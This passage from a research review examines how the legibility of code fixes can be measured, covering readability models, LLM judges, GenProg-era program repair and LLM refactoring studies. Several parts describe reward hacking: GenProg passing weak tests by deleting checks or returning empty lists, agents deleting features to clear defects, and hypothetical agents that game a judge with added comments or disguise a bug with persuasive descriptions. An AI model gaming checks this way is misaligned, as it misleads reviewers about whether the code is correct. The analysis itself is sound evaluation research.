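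Combining the measures didn't help much. De Silva and colleagues trained a range of models on the same answers and on Buse and Weimer's ratings, and compared them with two naive strategies: always guessing the most common result, and guessing at random in proportion to how often each result occurred. Only 48% of the classifiers that predicted a snippet's average result did better than the naive strategies. De Silva and colleagues didn't try to predict how long readers took. The times ranged from 3 to 1,649 seconds, and much of that range reflects differences between readers rather than the code.

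Cognitive complexity, a score that penalises nesting, has somewhat better support. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 snippets. People took longer to read code with higher scores and found it harder, but the results for correct answers were mixed. Another study in Kadam's review compared 787,562 pairs of functions written by people and by AI, and found that complexity scores carried little information once the researchers controlled for size. A team can reasonably use a high score to decide which functions to look at first, but the evidence doesn't justify rejecting a fix for raising the score by two.

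### Is legibility only a matter of taste?

Readers disagree so much that legibility may not be measurable. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this view. It describes an ideal model that always gives the most popular of three labels (readable, neutral or unreadable). Even this model would match an individual's label only 64% of the time in one set of ratings and 47% in another. In Buse and Weimer's data, some students gave one fragment of parser code 5 out of 5 and others gave it 1.

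But taste should be consistent, and much of this disagreement isn't. Vitale and colleagues drew 384 pairs of ratings from each dataset, each pair from the same person, and looked for a rational explanation of the difference between the two ratings. They accepted reasons they disagreed with, such as a preference for less descriptive names, but still found none for 32% of the pairs in Buse and Weimer's data and 23% in Scalabrino's. One student, for example, rated one snippet neutral and a very similar one readable. Such inconsistency looks more like carelessness or fatigue than taste, and averaging over many raters removes much of it.

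Readers who work together also agree more. Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, had ten Java developers from one company rate the same 30 snippets. Agreement on readability was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.80 on whether code was too deeply nested, 0.67 on whether names were clear, and 0.53 on whether the code used familiar patterns. The study was small, and some of the agreement may reflect the company's habits. But a team's own shared habits are what matter when it decides whether to accept a fix.

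A reader who is wrong about whether `count_overdue` counts an invoice due today has misunderstood the function, however pleasant it was to read. Whether the code needs more comments may well be a matter of taste. Disagreement among readers doesn't show that legibility is imaginary, but it is a reason to use several readers and ask them factual questions.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can rate thousands of snippets overnight, so the main question is how well its ratings match people's. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called CoReEval. Ten models scored 656 snippets that people had already rated, with varied prompts and settings, producing more than 1.4 million judgements. The correlation between the models' scores and people's was 0.25 in Java, lower than the 0.31 of Scalabrino's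 older model. It was 0.02 in Python and zero in CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips.

The models also rated more snippets readable than people did (65% versus 44% overall, and 49% versus 16% for CUDA). Average scores ranged from 3.39 to 4.01 out of 5 depending on the model, so a fix could appear to improve code only because a different model scored the second version. The larger models' scores were generally closer to people's.

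When the judges explained their scores, over 82% of the points they mentioned concerned comments, naming, indentation or structure. Ouédraogo and colleagues then gave them criteria that developers had said they cared about. For ordinary Java code, the judges went from mentioning nesting in 12% of their explanations to 85%, but their scores came no closer to people's. Their scores did move closer to people's for Java test code, which follows stricter conventions.

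These models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and newer ones do better. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) gave one of CoReEval's prompts to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and compared both with the older readability models on six sets of human ratings. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores had an average correlation of 0.537 with the human ratings, ranging from 0.206 on Buse and Weimer's snippets to 0.759 on a small set of complete programs. People rated one of Buse and Weimer's snippets 2.6 out of 5 on average. GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18 out of 20, even though its response mentioned the snippet's one-letter variable name, unexplained `false` arguments and very long last line.

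Wang and Barr's own model uses language models in a different way, to measure how predictable code is. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the token's *surprisal* is

*s* = −log₂ *p*

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. A variable name that suits its context has a lower surprisal than a vague or misleading one. The model adds up 11 weighted features, so anyone can look up which feature lowered a snippet's score. Five are based on surprisal, two measure how closely related the names and operations are in meaning, and four are traditional ones such as the length of the longest line.

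Wang and Barr also measured how often each model gave code a lower score after they damaged it. They took 100 Java classes and 100 Python classes from well-maintained projects and damaged each one in up to 13 ways, such as deleting comments, scrambling names or inserting irrelevant code.

| Model | Average correlation with human ratings | Lower score for damaged Java | Lower score for damaged Python |
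|---|---|---|---|
| Posnett | 0.528 | 33.5% | 46.0% |
| Scalabrino | 0.494 | 61.4% | – |
| Dorn | 0.416 | 79.8% | 68.4% |
| Mi | 0.284 | 41.4% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.513 | 94.5% | 89.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.537 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Wang and Barr | 0.638 | 93.8% | 87.6% |

Posnett's model has nearly the same correlation with ratings as GPT-6.1 Sol, but it misses two thirds of the damage in Java. A team that chose a model only by its correlation with ratings could pick one that is of little use for judging changes. The figures may slightly overstate the new model's performance, since Wang and Barr chose its features using all six datasets. They also assumed, without asking people, that every kind of damage made the code less readable. Scrambled names are also much easier to notice than the difference between two competent fixes.

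LLM judges have other biases that matter for fixes. Kadam reports that they tend to favour longer answers, and that they prefer longer explanations of code while developers prefer shorter ones. Most of this evidence concerns prose, so it is uncertain how much length affects readability scores for code. In another study that Kadam cites, every judge tested changed its scores for code after superficial edits such as renamed variables or added comments. An agent rewarded by such a judge might add comments to try to raise its score.

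### Choosing the easier of two versions

Comparing the legibility of two pieces of code may be easier than scoring one. Suppose one reviewer rates two functions 2 and 3, and a more generous colleague rates them 4 and 5. Their scores differ, but both find the second function easier to understand. A model that predicts only the order doesn't have to account for how generous each reviewer is.

De Silva and colleagues tested this idea by turning their 150 rated snippets into pairs. Models had to predict which snippet in a pair people had found easier, or that there was no difference. The models that predicted average human results beat naive guessing in 96.8% of configurations. XGBoost, a standard method, had scored 0.626 out of 1 when predicting how well people would answer questions about a single snippet, slightly below the 0.629 for guessing. On pairs, it scored 0.886, against 0.440 for guessing.

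Part of the gain comes from the lower baseline, since a model has more room to improve on 0.440 than on 0.629. Predicting individual readers' choices was also harder, and several methods did worse than guessing. The biggest limitation for judging fixes is that each pair contained two unrelated snippets, whereas the versions before and after a fix may differ by only one line. In that case, most of the features these models rely on barely change.

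De Silva and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on comparing code snippets, without training it on the task. It did 27% better than guessing at choosing the snippet that people would answer questions about more accurately, but only 5% better at choosing the one they would rate more readable. The study calls code "deceptive" when people say they understand it but then answer questions about it incorrectly, and GPT-5.4 did 21% worse than guessing at choosing the less deceptive snippet. When the snippet that people thought they understood better was the more deceptive one, GPT-5.4 and a second model usually chose it too. An LLM judge may therefore approve the fixes that mislead people.

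The order in which a judge sees the two versions can also decide the result. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked 13 models to choose between Python solutions that differed in commenting, modularity, efficiency or readability, showing each pair once in each order. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, never chose the same solution both times in the basic version of the test, because it was choosing by position. GPT-5-mini's ratings resembled those of the 73 human experts in aggregate but differed sharply on individual pairs. Anyone who uses a judge to compare fixes should run it in both orders and count a changed choice as a tie.

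De Silva and colleagues also surveyed 38 practitioners, who considered both kinds of prediction useful but preferred comparisons for refactoring and code review. The practitioners also wanted predictions to come with an explanation and a suggested improvement.

### Four ways to score a fix

A fix involves two versions of the code and the diff between them, so there is more to measure than in a single snippet. The simplest options are to subtract the old version's score from the new version's, count the changed lines, or measure the complexity that the fix adds. Here is how four edits to the original invoice function score on each measure. Only the first is a good fix for the nested `if`s.

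| Edit | Lines removed and added | Cognitive complexity | Posnett's readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the conditions with `and` | 3 and 2 | 6 → 4 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| Add a suppression comment | 1 and 1 | 6 → 6 | 0.52 → 0.52 |
| Rename `invoice` to `x` and `total` to `n` | 6 and 6 | 6 → 6 | 0.52 → 0.52 |
| Replace `<` with `<=` | 1 and 1 | 6 → 6 | 0.52 → 0.52 |

Posnett's readability score, which here ignores the text of the comment, ranks the good fix last. The count of changed lines ranks it behind both the suppression and the edit that introduces a bug. Cognitive complexity correctly identifies the good fix but does not distinguish among the other three.

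**A before-and-after score** is useful because anything the fix leaves alone mostly cancels out. Its quality depends on the model behind it, and the experiment with lambda expressions shows how badly a model can misjudge a rewrite. It also doesn't measure how hard the diff is to review. An agent could raise the score by tidying unrelated code in the same file, which gives the reviewer more to check, or by deleting a complicated feature. With Posnett's model, it could raise the score just by breaking up lines.

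**The size of the change** is a rough guide to how much a reviewer has to read, but a fix may be large because the bug is large. *Excess edit distance* accounts for this by subtracting the size of the smallest known fix, so it requires knowing that fix first. Neither measure takes into account what the new lines contain, and a single line can suppress a warning or hold a lot of logic.

**Added complexity** works best as a measure for fixes meant to simplify code. It wrongly penalizes many bug fixes, which have to add a condition because a missing condition was the bug. For example, if a function crashes on invoices with no due date, the right fix is an `if` inside the loop that skips them, but this adds two points of cognitive complexity. A programmer can also lower the score by moving conditions into a badly named helper such as `add_if_late`, or by leaving out a check that the program needs.

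**A reader's accuracy and time** are the measures that come closest to the definition of legibility. The tester shows reviewers a set of diffs, some correct and some subtly wrong, and asks what each one changes and whether to accept it. The wrong diffs are essential for detecting reviewers who approve everything without reading. If nine fixes out of ten are right, such a reviewer will still be correct 90% of the time, so the tester should report separately how many wrong fixes the reviewers accepted and how many right ones they rejected. Time is meaningful only alongside those figures, because reviewers can approve a misleading fix very quickly.

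Reviewers differ so much in speed that each one should judge both kinds of fix being compared, such as short edits and full function rewrites. No reviewer should see the same bug twice, since they would remember the answer. Even then, a test of the diff doesn't show whether someone who opens the file a year later will understand the code. To test that, the tester has to show the finished function to a different group and ask what it does.

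An agent rewarded for reviewers' approval could also game this measure by learning to write persuasive descriptions. For example, it could make the `<=` bug look like a business rule by adding a comment beside it that invoices become overdue on the due date. The tester can reduce this risk by deciding independently which fixes are correct and giving no credit when reviewers approve a wrong one.

Because such tests are expensive, they are most practical for checking whether a cheaper score works. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) begins to do this with annotations from 120 developers and a composite score for AI-written code that combines readability, adherence to a developer's style and ease of review. Across six families of models, the composite correlated at 0.92 with the share of tasks the models solved at the first attempt. That may help someone choose a model, but a correlation across model averages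 can't show which of two passing fixes a reviewer would understand better.

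## What did automated program repair show before language models?

As early as 2012, researchers studied how well people understood fixes made by GenProg, a tool introduced in 2009 that repaired C code by trial and error. GenProg had no model of how programmers write. Tests were its only guide to what the code should do, so it optimised only for passing them.

### Searching for a patch

Researchers in this field call a fix a *patch*. GenProg starts with a buggy program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. Yuan and Banzhaf (2017), in *ARJA*, describe the search that follows:

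1. GenProg runs the tests and gives each statement a weight for how likely it is to contain the bug.
2. It creates a set of random patches. Each is a list of edits that delete a statement, replace it with another, or insert another before it. GenProg copies all new code from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It applies each patch, runs the tests and favours the patches that pass the most.
4. It cuts pairs of patches in two and swaps the ends, then adds new random edits.
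5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a patch passes every test or time runs out.

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, at a cost of $8 per fix.

To see how this search can go wrong, suppose a shop's program rejects invoices with a total of zero, although the shop gives away free samples. GenProg worked on C, but the idea is the same in Python:

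```diff
 def add_invoice(ledger, invoice):
-    if invoice.total <= 0:
-        raise ValueError("invalid total")
     ledger.append(invoice)
```

The right fix is to change `<=` to `<`. GenProg moves whole statements, so it can make that change only if the corrected statement already exists elsewhere in the program, but it can easily delete the check. If one test adds a free invoice and no test adds an invoice with a negative total, the deletion passes every test. It also lowers the function's cognitive complexity from 1 to 0.

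### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

One of GenProg's patches became a well-known example of specification gaming. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

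Weak tests similarly explained many of the 55 reported repairs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the tests on patches from GenProg and two related tools, and found that some of the tests checked very little. For the image library LibTIFF, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had exited without reporting an error, so a patch could pass while producing the wrong image.

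The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test system ran it on the patched copy of PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash the script that was supposed to report the failure, and the system counted the crash as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 patches reported for PHP actually passed the tests.

Qi and colleagues then checked whether the plausible patches, those that passed the tests, were correct. They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, by deleting code, making a condition always true or always false, or making a function return early.

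| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 | All |

Kali did at least as well as the more elaborate tools, partly because counting passed tests gave GenProg's search very little guidance. Most of the bugs came with only one failing test, so the count could not show partial progress toward a fix. RSRepair, which picks edits at random, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg.

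Some of the deletions were dangerous. In LibTIFF, the patches removed a faulty check for numbers too large to store instead of fixing it. This brought back an old vulnerability that let attackers run their own code. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

Better tests blocked GenProg's wrong patches but didn't lead it to correct ones. When Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts and added tests that exposed the bad patches, GenProg produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The edits GenProg could make probably didn't include a correct patch for most of these bugs.

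*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) judges GenProg more favorably, attributing the gap between 55 repairs and 2 partly to tests that specified the bugs poorly and to possible subjectivity in judging patches. Subjectivity can't explain much of the gap, because Qi and colleagues supplied a failing test for every patch they called wrong. The Java study also found that its own version of GenProg correctly repaired 5 of 224 bugs and was the only tool in the study to find a patch for four bugs. An earlier report on those 224 bugs, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (Martinez, Durieux and colleagues, 2015), examined 84 patches from three tools by hand and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect. The researchers lacked the expertise to judge the other 12.

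### When a deletion is informative

A programmer can still learn from a wrong deletion. If removing code makes every test pass, the bug may be in that code, or there may be no test that checks what the code is for. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) ran a Java version of Kali on 1,918 failed builds, each with exactly one failing or crashing test. Kali found a deletion that passed the tests for 52 of them (2.7%), compared with 27 of the 105 bugs in the older experiment. Ginelli and colleagues suspect that the earlier collections of bugs were too small or too selective to show how rarely deletion works.

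| Why the tests accepted the deletion | Builds |
|---|---|
| The deletion was a correct fix | 2 |
| No test checked the deleted behaviour | 24 |
| The failing test passes or fails at random | 11 |
| The failing test was itself wrong | 9 |
| The deletion prevented the test's check from running | 6 |

In one of the last six cases, a test checked an object's priority only if the object had one. The patch deleted the line that set the priority, so the test had nothing to check. In another build, a test wrongly required a vehicle's speed to be 10 instead of 0. The patch deleted a line from the code that compares reports, so any two reports counted as equal, including the correct one and the test's incorrect one.

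These deletions are better evidence about the tests than about where the bug is. Developers fixed 19 of the 52 builds by changing the tests and 14 by changing the program. For the rest, Ginelli and colleagues found no fix or could not isolate one. The developer's change overlapped with the deletion in only 4 of the 14 program fixes. Kali had looked more useful for finding bugs in the 2015 experiment, where 13 of its 24 wrong patches changed the same line as the developer. For either set of bugs, though, a programmer who sees a deletion pass the tests should first check what the tests are missing.

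### A test of maintainability

Fry, Landau and Weimer (*A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, 2012) recruited 157 people: 41 students and 116 workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site. They excluded those with very low scores and analysed the answers of the remaining 102. The patches addressed 32 real bugs in programs such as PHP and the network tool Wireshark. Some patches came from GenProg and others from programmers, including some that programmers later undid.

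Each participant saw 23 pieces of C code, each 50 lines long, and answered one question about each. The researchers took the types of question from an earlier study of what programmers ask while maintaining code:

- What conditions must hold for the program to reach this line?
- What is the value of this variable here?
- Which variables can this line use?
- Given these values, which lines will run next?

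No participant saw more than one version of the code for the same bug. Fry and colleagues compared participants' accuracy and time to reach a correct answer with the results for the original, buggy code.

Fry and colleagues judged GenProg's patches slightly less maintainable than human ones overall, though accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of patch. People took 20.9% longer to reach correct answers for human patches that had lasted than for the unpatched code. When Fry and colleagues added comments written by another program to GenProg's patches, the ranking reversed, and people reached correct answers 10.6% faster than for the unpatched code. The comments described what had changed, in the form "if X, do Y instead of Z", without explaining why.

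The machine-written comments probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much of the advantage over human patches came from them, because nobody tested the human patches with such comments. The human patches came with the programmers' own commit messages instead.

A bigger problem is that most of GenProg's patches were wrong. Qi and colleagues point out that deleting code leaves less to understand, which makes the result less surprising. They also question the value of an understandability study in which obviously incorrect patches went unnoticed. Fry and colleagues deliberately set correctness aside, and people can answer questions about code that is wrong. But legibility includes being able to tell whether code is right, and none of the study's questions tested that.

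In the study's opening example, a PHP function sometimes reported that two strings matched when one was longer than the other. A programmer fixed it by deleting three lines. GenProg changed PHP's `trim` function, which strips unwanted characters, such as spaces, from the ends of a string. The original code removed trailing characters only if they were on a list. The patched code, as printed in the study, always removes exactly one trailing character, so `trim("total")` would return `"tota"`. Fry and colleagues reported that this patch passed all of PHP's 8,471 regression tests, probably because the test system was faulty. Compared with the original code, participants were 6.05% more accurate on the documented GenProg patch and 0.25% less accurate on the programmer's correct fix.

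People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their confidence in an answer correlated at only 0.18 with whether it was right, and their ratings of the code's maintainability correlated even less with correctness, at 0.13. When asked what makes code maintainable, they most often mentioned descriptive variable names, which did not predict accuracy in this study. For one short, heavily commented patch, 20% of answers were correct, compared with 75% for a terse piece of code with no comments.

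### Patches that look human

If GenProg's patches looked odd because it made random edits, an obvious remedy was to imitate programmers. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches*, examined more than 60,000 human patches and turned the most common kinds into templates for a tool called PAR. One template adds a check that a value exists before the program uses it:

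```diff
-sendReminder(customer.getEmail());
+if (customer != null) {
+    sendReminder(customer.getEmail());
+}
```

PAR produced patches that passed the tests for 27 of 119 Java bugs, compared with 16 for GenProg. Kim and colleagues also asked 89 students and 164 developers to judge patches, and the participants found PAR's more acceptable than GenProg's.

But a patch can look acceptable and still be wrong. A careful programmer might write the check above, and it stops the crash. If every invoice should have a customer, though, the check also hides why this one doesn't, and somebody never gets a reminder. Qi and colleagues complained that the acceptability study had apparently not investigated whether the patches were correct. They could not check this themselves because they never obtained PAR's patches, despite repeated requests.

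Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, objected to using programmers' approval as the standard for judging patches. The paper argued that understandability, correctness and completeness are separate goals that can conflict, depending on how people use the repair tool. ClearView, for example, patches running programs to keep them working through an attack and doesn't touch their source code, so it makes little sense to ask whether a programmer would like its patches. People do need to understand a patch that joins a codebase, but their approval is no substitute for checking that it works.

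A patch can be correct without looking like a programmer's. In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), Wang, Wen and colleagues collected 177 correct patches from ten Java repair tools and found that 45 differed in form from the developer's fix.

### What developers said they would trust

*Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2021) reports a June 2021 survey of 103 software practitioners. Most (72%) were willing to review automatically generated patches, but the same share would review no more than five before losing interest or trust. Almost two thirds would wait no longer than an hour for them.

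Additional test cases were the most popular source of trust, with 93% saying that giving them to the tool would increase theirs. To check a patch, 85% wanted to know where the tool had located the fault and the fix, and 79% wanted to see the tests it had generated. In open-ended answers, some also mentioned reviewing the patch by hand, the tool's reputation, or an explanation of the patch. Noller and colleagues conclude that full trust requires manual review, so people still need to be able to understand the patch even when there are tests.

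The tools of the time fell well short of these expectations. Noller and colleagues gave several of them an hour per bug on 60 bugs and looked only at each tool's first ten plausible patches. GenProg produced no correct patch in the standard set-up. The best tool correctly fixed 8 bugs, and the researchers had given it the exact line to fix.

Survey answers may differ from what people do, but there is some evidence from practice. In *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction*, Koyuncu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2017) found that Linux kernel maintainers accepted handwritten patches more quickly than tool-assisted ones. The two groups of patches addressed different kinds of bugs, so the difference may not reflect distrust of the tools.

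### From strange patches to fluent ones

GenProg's low success rate is weak evidence of how well language models repair code, because they can write new code, read a bug report and repair many bugs that GenProg could not. But tests are a weak target for language models too. A coding agent that edits until the tests pass is also searching for a plausible patch, and in Wynter's experiment agents often cleared defects by deleting the feature that contained them. The effect of comments may also apply to language models, since a generated description can help a reader follow a patch whether or not the patch is right, and language models write much more persuasive descriptions than the program that Fry and colleagues used.

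The biggest difference is in how a wrong patch looks. GenProg's were often nonsensical, and a reviewer who saw the invoice check disappear would probably ask why. A language model could pass the same tests like this:

```diff
 def add_invoice(ledger, invoice):
-    if invoice.total <= 0:
-        raise ValueError("invalid total")
+    if invoice.total is None:
+        raise ValueError("missing total")
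     ledger.append(invoice)
```

This version accepts free samples but, like the deletion, it also accepts an invoice for minus £500. But it has a sensible condition and a clear error message, so a reviewer has to think about negative totals to notice that anything is missing.

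## Do language models that tidy code make it easier to read?

GenProg could only delete, copy and move whole statements. A language model can rename variables, split functions or rewrite an entire class, and developers now ask models to do this, either to clear warnings or just to clean up. Researchers have mostly studied the results by counting warnings and calculating scores, and a few have asked people which version they prefer. Studies that test whether people understand the tidied code better, by asking them questions about it, are hard to find.

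### Tidying a hundred Python classes

Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026), in *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, had a language model refactor the 100 classes in ClassEval, a set of Python programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. They gave the model each reference solution and a list of 29 kinds of refactoring from Fowler's catalogue, and told it to apply any that fit. They did this ten times for each class.

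The number of warnings fell, but mainly those about style. In one class, warnings from the linter Flake8 dropped from 22 to 10, partly because the new version had fewer overlong lines. Reports of deeper design problems barely changed, and cognitive complexity fell slightly. Midolo and colleagues also scored both versions from 0 to 1 with Scalabrino's readability model. The mean fell from 0.620 to 0.596, and the score got worse in 70.7% of tasks.

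One of the classes was a calculator for complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The original had a plain, step-by-step method for each operation. The model moved the shared structure into a helper and passed each operation to it as an unnamed `lambda` function. In simplified form, the change looked like this:

```python
# before
def add(x, y):
    real = x.real + y.real
    imaginary = x.imag + y.imag
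    return complex(real, imaginary)

def multiply(x, y):
    real = x.real * y.real - x.imag * y.imag
    imaginary = x.real * y.imag + x.imag * y.real
    return complex(real, imaginary)

# after
def _calculate(x, y, operation):
    return complex(*operation(x.real, x.imag, y.real, y.imag))

def add(x, y):
    return _calculate(x, y, lambda a, b, c, d: (a + c, b + d))

def multiply(x, y):
    return _calculate(x, y, lambda a, b, c, d: (a*c - b*d, a*d + b*c))
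```

Someone checking the old `multiply` can compare two labelled lines with the textbook formula. In the new version, they have to find `_calculate`, work out which letter stands for which part of which number, and remember that the real part comes first in the pair. The new code has less repetition, but the repetition did little harm. The rules for adding and multiplying complex numbers won't change, so somebody is unlikely to update one method and forget the other.

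Midolo and colleagues describe this kind of over-abstraction as a recurring pattern. Across the ten runs, the model extracted a method 950 times. It rarely used the two refactorings on the list that most directly help a reader, renaming a variable only five times and introducing a variable to explain a complicated expression only 11 times.

The complex-number example is more convincing than the average score. That score came from a readability model, and two other such models have given lower scores to `lambda` expressions that people preferred. The rewrites may also have scored lower because they dropped comments, which Scalabrino's model takes into account. The fall of 0.024 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.10 in the original classes' scores. The paper calls its model GPT-4o, but the researchers ran gpt-4o-mini, a smaller version from July 2024, and current models are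 much more capable. The researchers also told it to apply a list of refactorings but did not tell it to make the code readable.

The readability score probably fell in Midolo and colleagues' study, though by too little to say whether a reader would notice. They report that the difference was not statistically significant, which is misleading because their test was one-sided and could detect only an improvement. Its p-value of 1.000 is what such a test gives when scores clearly move the other way. Running it in the opposite direction, on the statistic they report, gives a p-value below 0.001. Their 95% confidence interval for the average change, from −0.038 to −0.010, also excludes zero.

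Some rewrites also broke the code. In an average run, about 16% of the refactored classes failed at least one test. In one of these, a hotel booking system, the original `check_in` method refused guests who tried to take more rooms than they had booked. The model split the method into helpers with names like `is_room_booked` and `remove_booking`. The new version reads almost like English, and Midolo and colleagues call it clearer. But it treats every mismatch in the number of rooms as a guest taking fewer than they booked, so a guest who booked two rooms and asks for three ends up with a booking for minus one room. A reader who relied on the helper names could easily miss the error.

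### Commits that promise better readability

Horikawa and colleagues studied what coding agents do in real projects. They searched the messages for about 1.4 million agent commits (saved sets of changes) for words such as "readability" and "clarity", and found them in 0.3%. For 403 commits that changed Python files, they scored the code before and after the change.

By these scores, many of the commits made the code worse. The *maintainability index*, which is supposed to be higher for code that is easier to maintain, fell in 56.1% of commits. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in 9.7%. The number of lines rose in 71.5%.

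But these metrics can penalise useful additions. The maintainability index combines the number of lines, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead's measures, which grow with the number of tokens. It therefore tends to fall when code gets longer, whatever the new lines are for. Suppose an agent adds this check to the invoice function:

```diff
     for invoice in invoices:
+        if invoice.due is None:
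+            logger.warning("Invoice %s has no due date", invoice.id)
+            continue
         if not invoice.paid and invoice.due < today:
             total += 1
```

Cyclomatic complexity goes up by one and the function is three lines longer, but a reader now knows that due dates can be missing and what the program does when they are. Agents often make such additions. In a sample of 231 readability commits that Horikawa and colleagues classified by hand, 24.2% improved documentation and 12.6% improved logging. The logging figure was 4.7% in an earlier study of human developers. Even moving a condition into a well-named helper such as `is_overdue` adds one to the total complexity of a file.

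Some of the commits also mixed tidying with unrelated work, so a new feature could account for the extra complexity. The median changes were small: six added lines, a 0.12 drop in the maintainability index and no change in cyclomatic complexity. A few large commits made the average changes much larger. At least one commit clearly improved the code by replacing tangled string formatting and error handling with a single call to a standard function, `json.dumps`.

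Horikawa and colleagues compared agents with people only on the kinds of problem they addressed, so the study doesn't show how people's commits score on the same metrics. Earlier research found that human changes meant to improve readability can lower readability scores too. The study is good evidence that agents' readability commits usually add code and rarely simplify control flow, but it doesn't establish that these commits make code harder to read.

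### Fixing code that has a known problem

The findings were more favourable to the models when researchers asked people. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (Nunes, Nadi and colleagues, 2025) tested two language models, Copilot Chat and Llama 3.1, on 127 issues that the analyser SonarQube had flagged in ten Java projects. Only 30% to 45% of the attempted fixes succeeded, depending on the model and prompt. Most of the others failed to compile, failed a test or left the issue in place.

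The researchers then showed 51 of the successful fixes to 45 computer science students, each beside the original method and in random order. The fix got the most votes in 35 comparisons and the original in seven. Students preferred the fix in all six comparisons where SonarQube had flagged high cognitive complexity. They liked fixes for a rule against "TODO" comments least, preferring the original in three of six comparisons and the fix in one. The easiest way to satisfy that rule is to delete the comment, which also removes the record of what the author still meant to do.

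These results conflict less with the ClassEval experiment than they appear to. Midolo and colleagues started with reference solutions, many of them already straightforward, and gave the model a long list of possible changes. Nunes and colleagues started with methods that had an identified problem and asked the model to fix it. Fixing a known problem gives a model more room to help and less room to do harm. The studies also used different measures, and human preferences are better evidence of readability than a model's score.

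The student study also has limits. It collected only 153 votes, an average of three per comparison, and the students saw only fixes that had passed every check. They chose the more readable version without having to show that they understood either one, and readers often overestimate their understanding.

Dantas and Maia (2026), in *Code readability assessment and improvement*, tested how well models follow a linter's advice about readability by giving them code with warnings from SonarLint, a version of the same analyser that runs in a programmer's editor. They conclude that combining models with these warnings is effective at reducing readability issues. According to their slides on the work, the models corrected between 70% and 79% of 616 short programs, some from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and some from earlier models. The rest kept their warnings or gained new ones.

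The result is encouraging, but "readability issue" here means a SonarLint warning under a rule that two evaluators had classified as being about readability. Clearing such a warning often helps, since unused variables and commented-out code distract readers. But these rules cover only a small part of what programmers do to make code readable. In *How do Developers Improve Code Readability* (2023), which Dantas also worked on, SonarQube detected only 26 of 370 readability improvements that developers had made.

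The slides also raise the question of whether the models corrected the code or simply removed the part that had triggered the warning. An earlier experiment by the group contains a clear case of removal. Fernandes, Maia and Dantas, in *How Readable Is LLM-Generated Code Snippets?* (2025), gave three models 298 short programs with SonarLint warnings. One program was an answer to the question of how to copy an array in Java, and it included this line:

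```java
int[] copy = original.clone();
```

The program never used `copy` afterwards, so SonarLint flagged it as an unused variable. Gemini deleted the line, which left `original` unused and caused a new warning. DeepSeek shortened it to `original.clone();`, which makes a copy and discards it. That cleared the warning, but the line now looks pointless, and a student trying to learn how to copy an array no longer sees where the copy goes. Fernandes and colleagues would count DeepSeek's version as corrected. By their count, DeepSeek corrected 83% of the programs, ChatGPT 76% and Gemini 62%, but some unknown share of these corrections may also have made the code harder to understand.

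### Editing a draft or choosing a better one

A model that revises its code after seeing warnings gets several attempts at the task. If the result is better than a single draft, the improvement may come from the warnings or just from the extra attempts. Kadam (October 2026) separates these explanations by comparing a feedback loop with repeated sampling, giving each the same number of calls to the model.

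The baseline was *best-of-n sampling*. With four calls, it works like this:

1. The model writes four separate answers to the same task.
2. A program discards answers that fail the example tests given in the task.
3. It runs static analysers on the rest and keeps the answer with the lowest weighted count of warnings.

The *analyser feedback loop* also uses four calls, one to write an answer and three to revise it. For each revision, the model is given up to three warnings, with security problems first. The program keeps a revision only if it passes the example tests and has fewer warnings than before.

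Here are the results for four models. The issue counts come from SonarQube, which included the other analysers' reports in its own. Claude Opus 5.5 marked readability and maintainability from 1 to 5, with an adjustment to stop it from favouring longer code.

| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines: single draft | Issues: best of four | Issues: feedback loop | Judge's mark: single draft | Mark: best of four | Mark: feedback loop |
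|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
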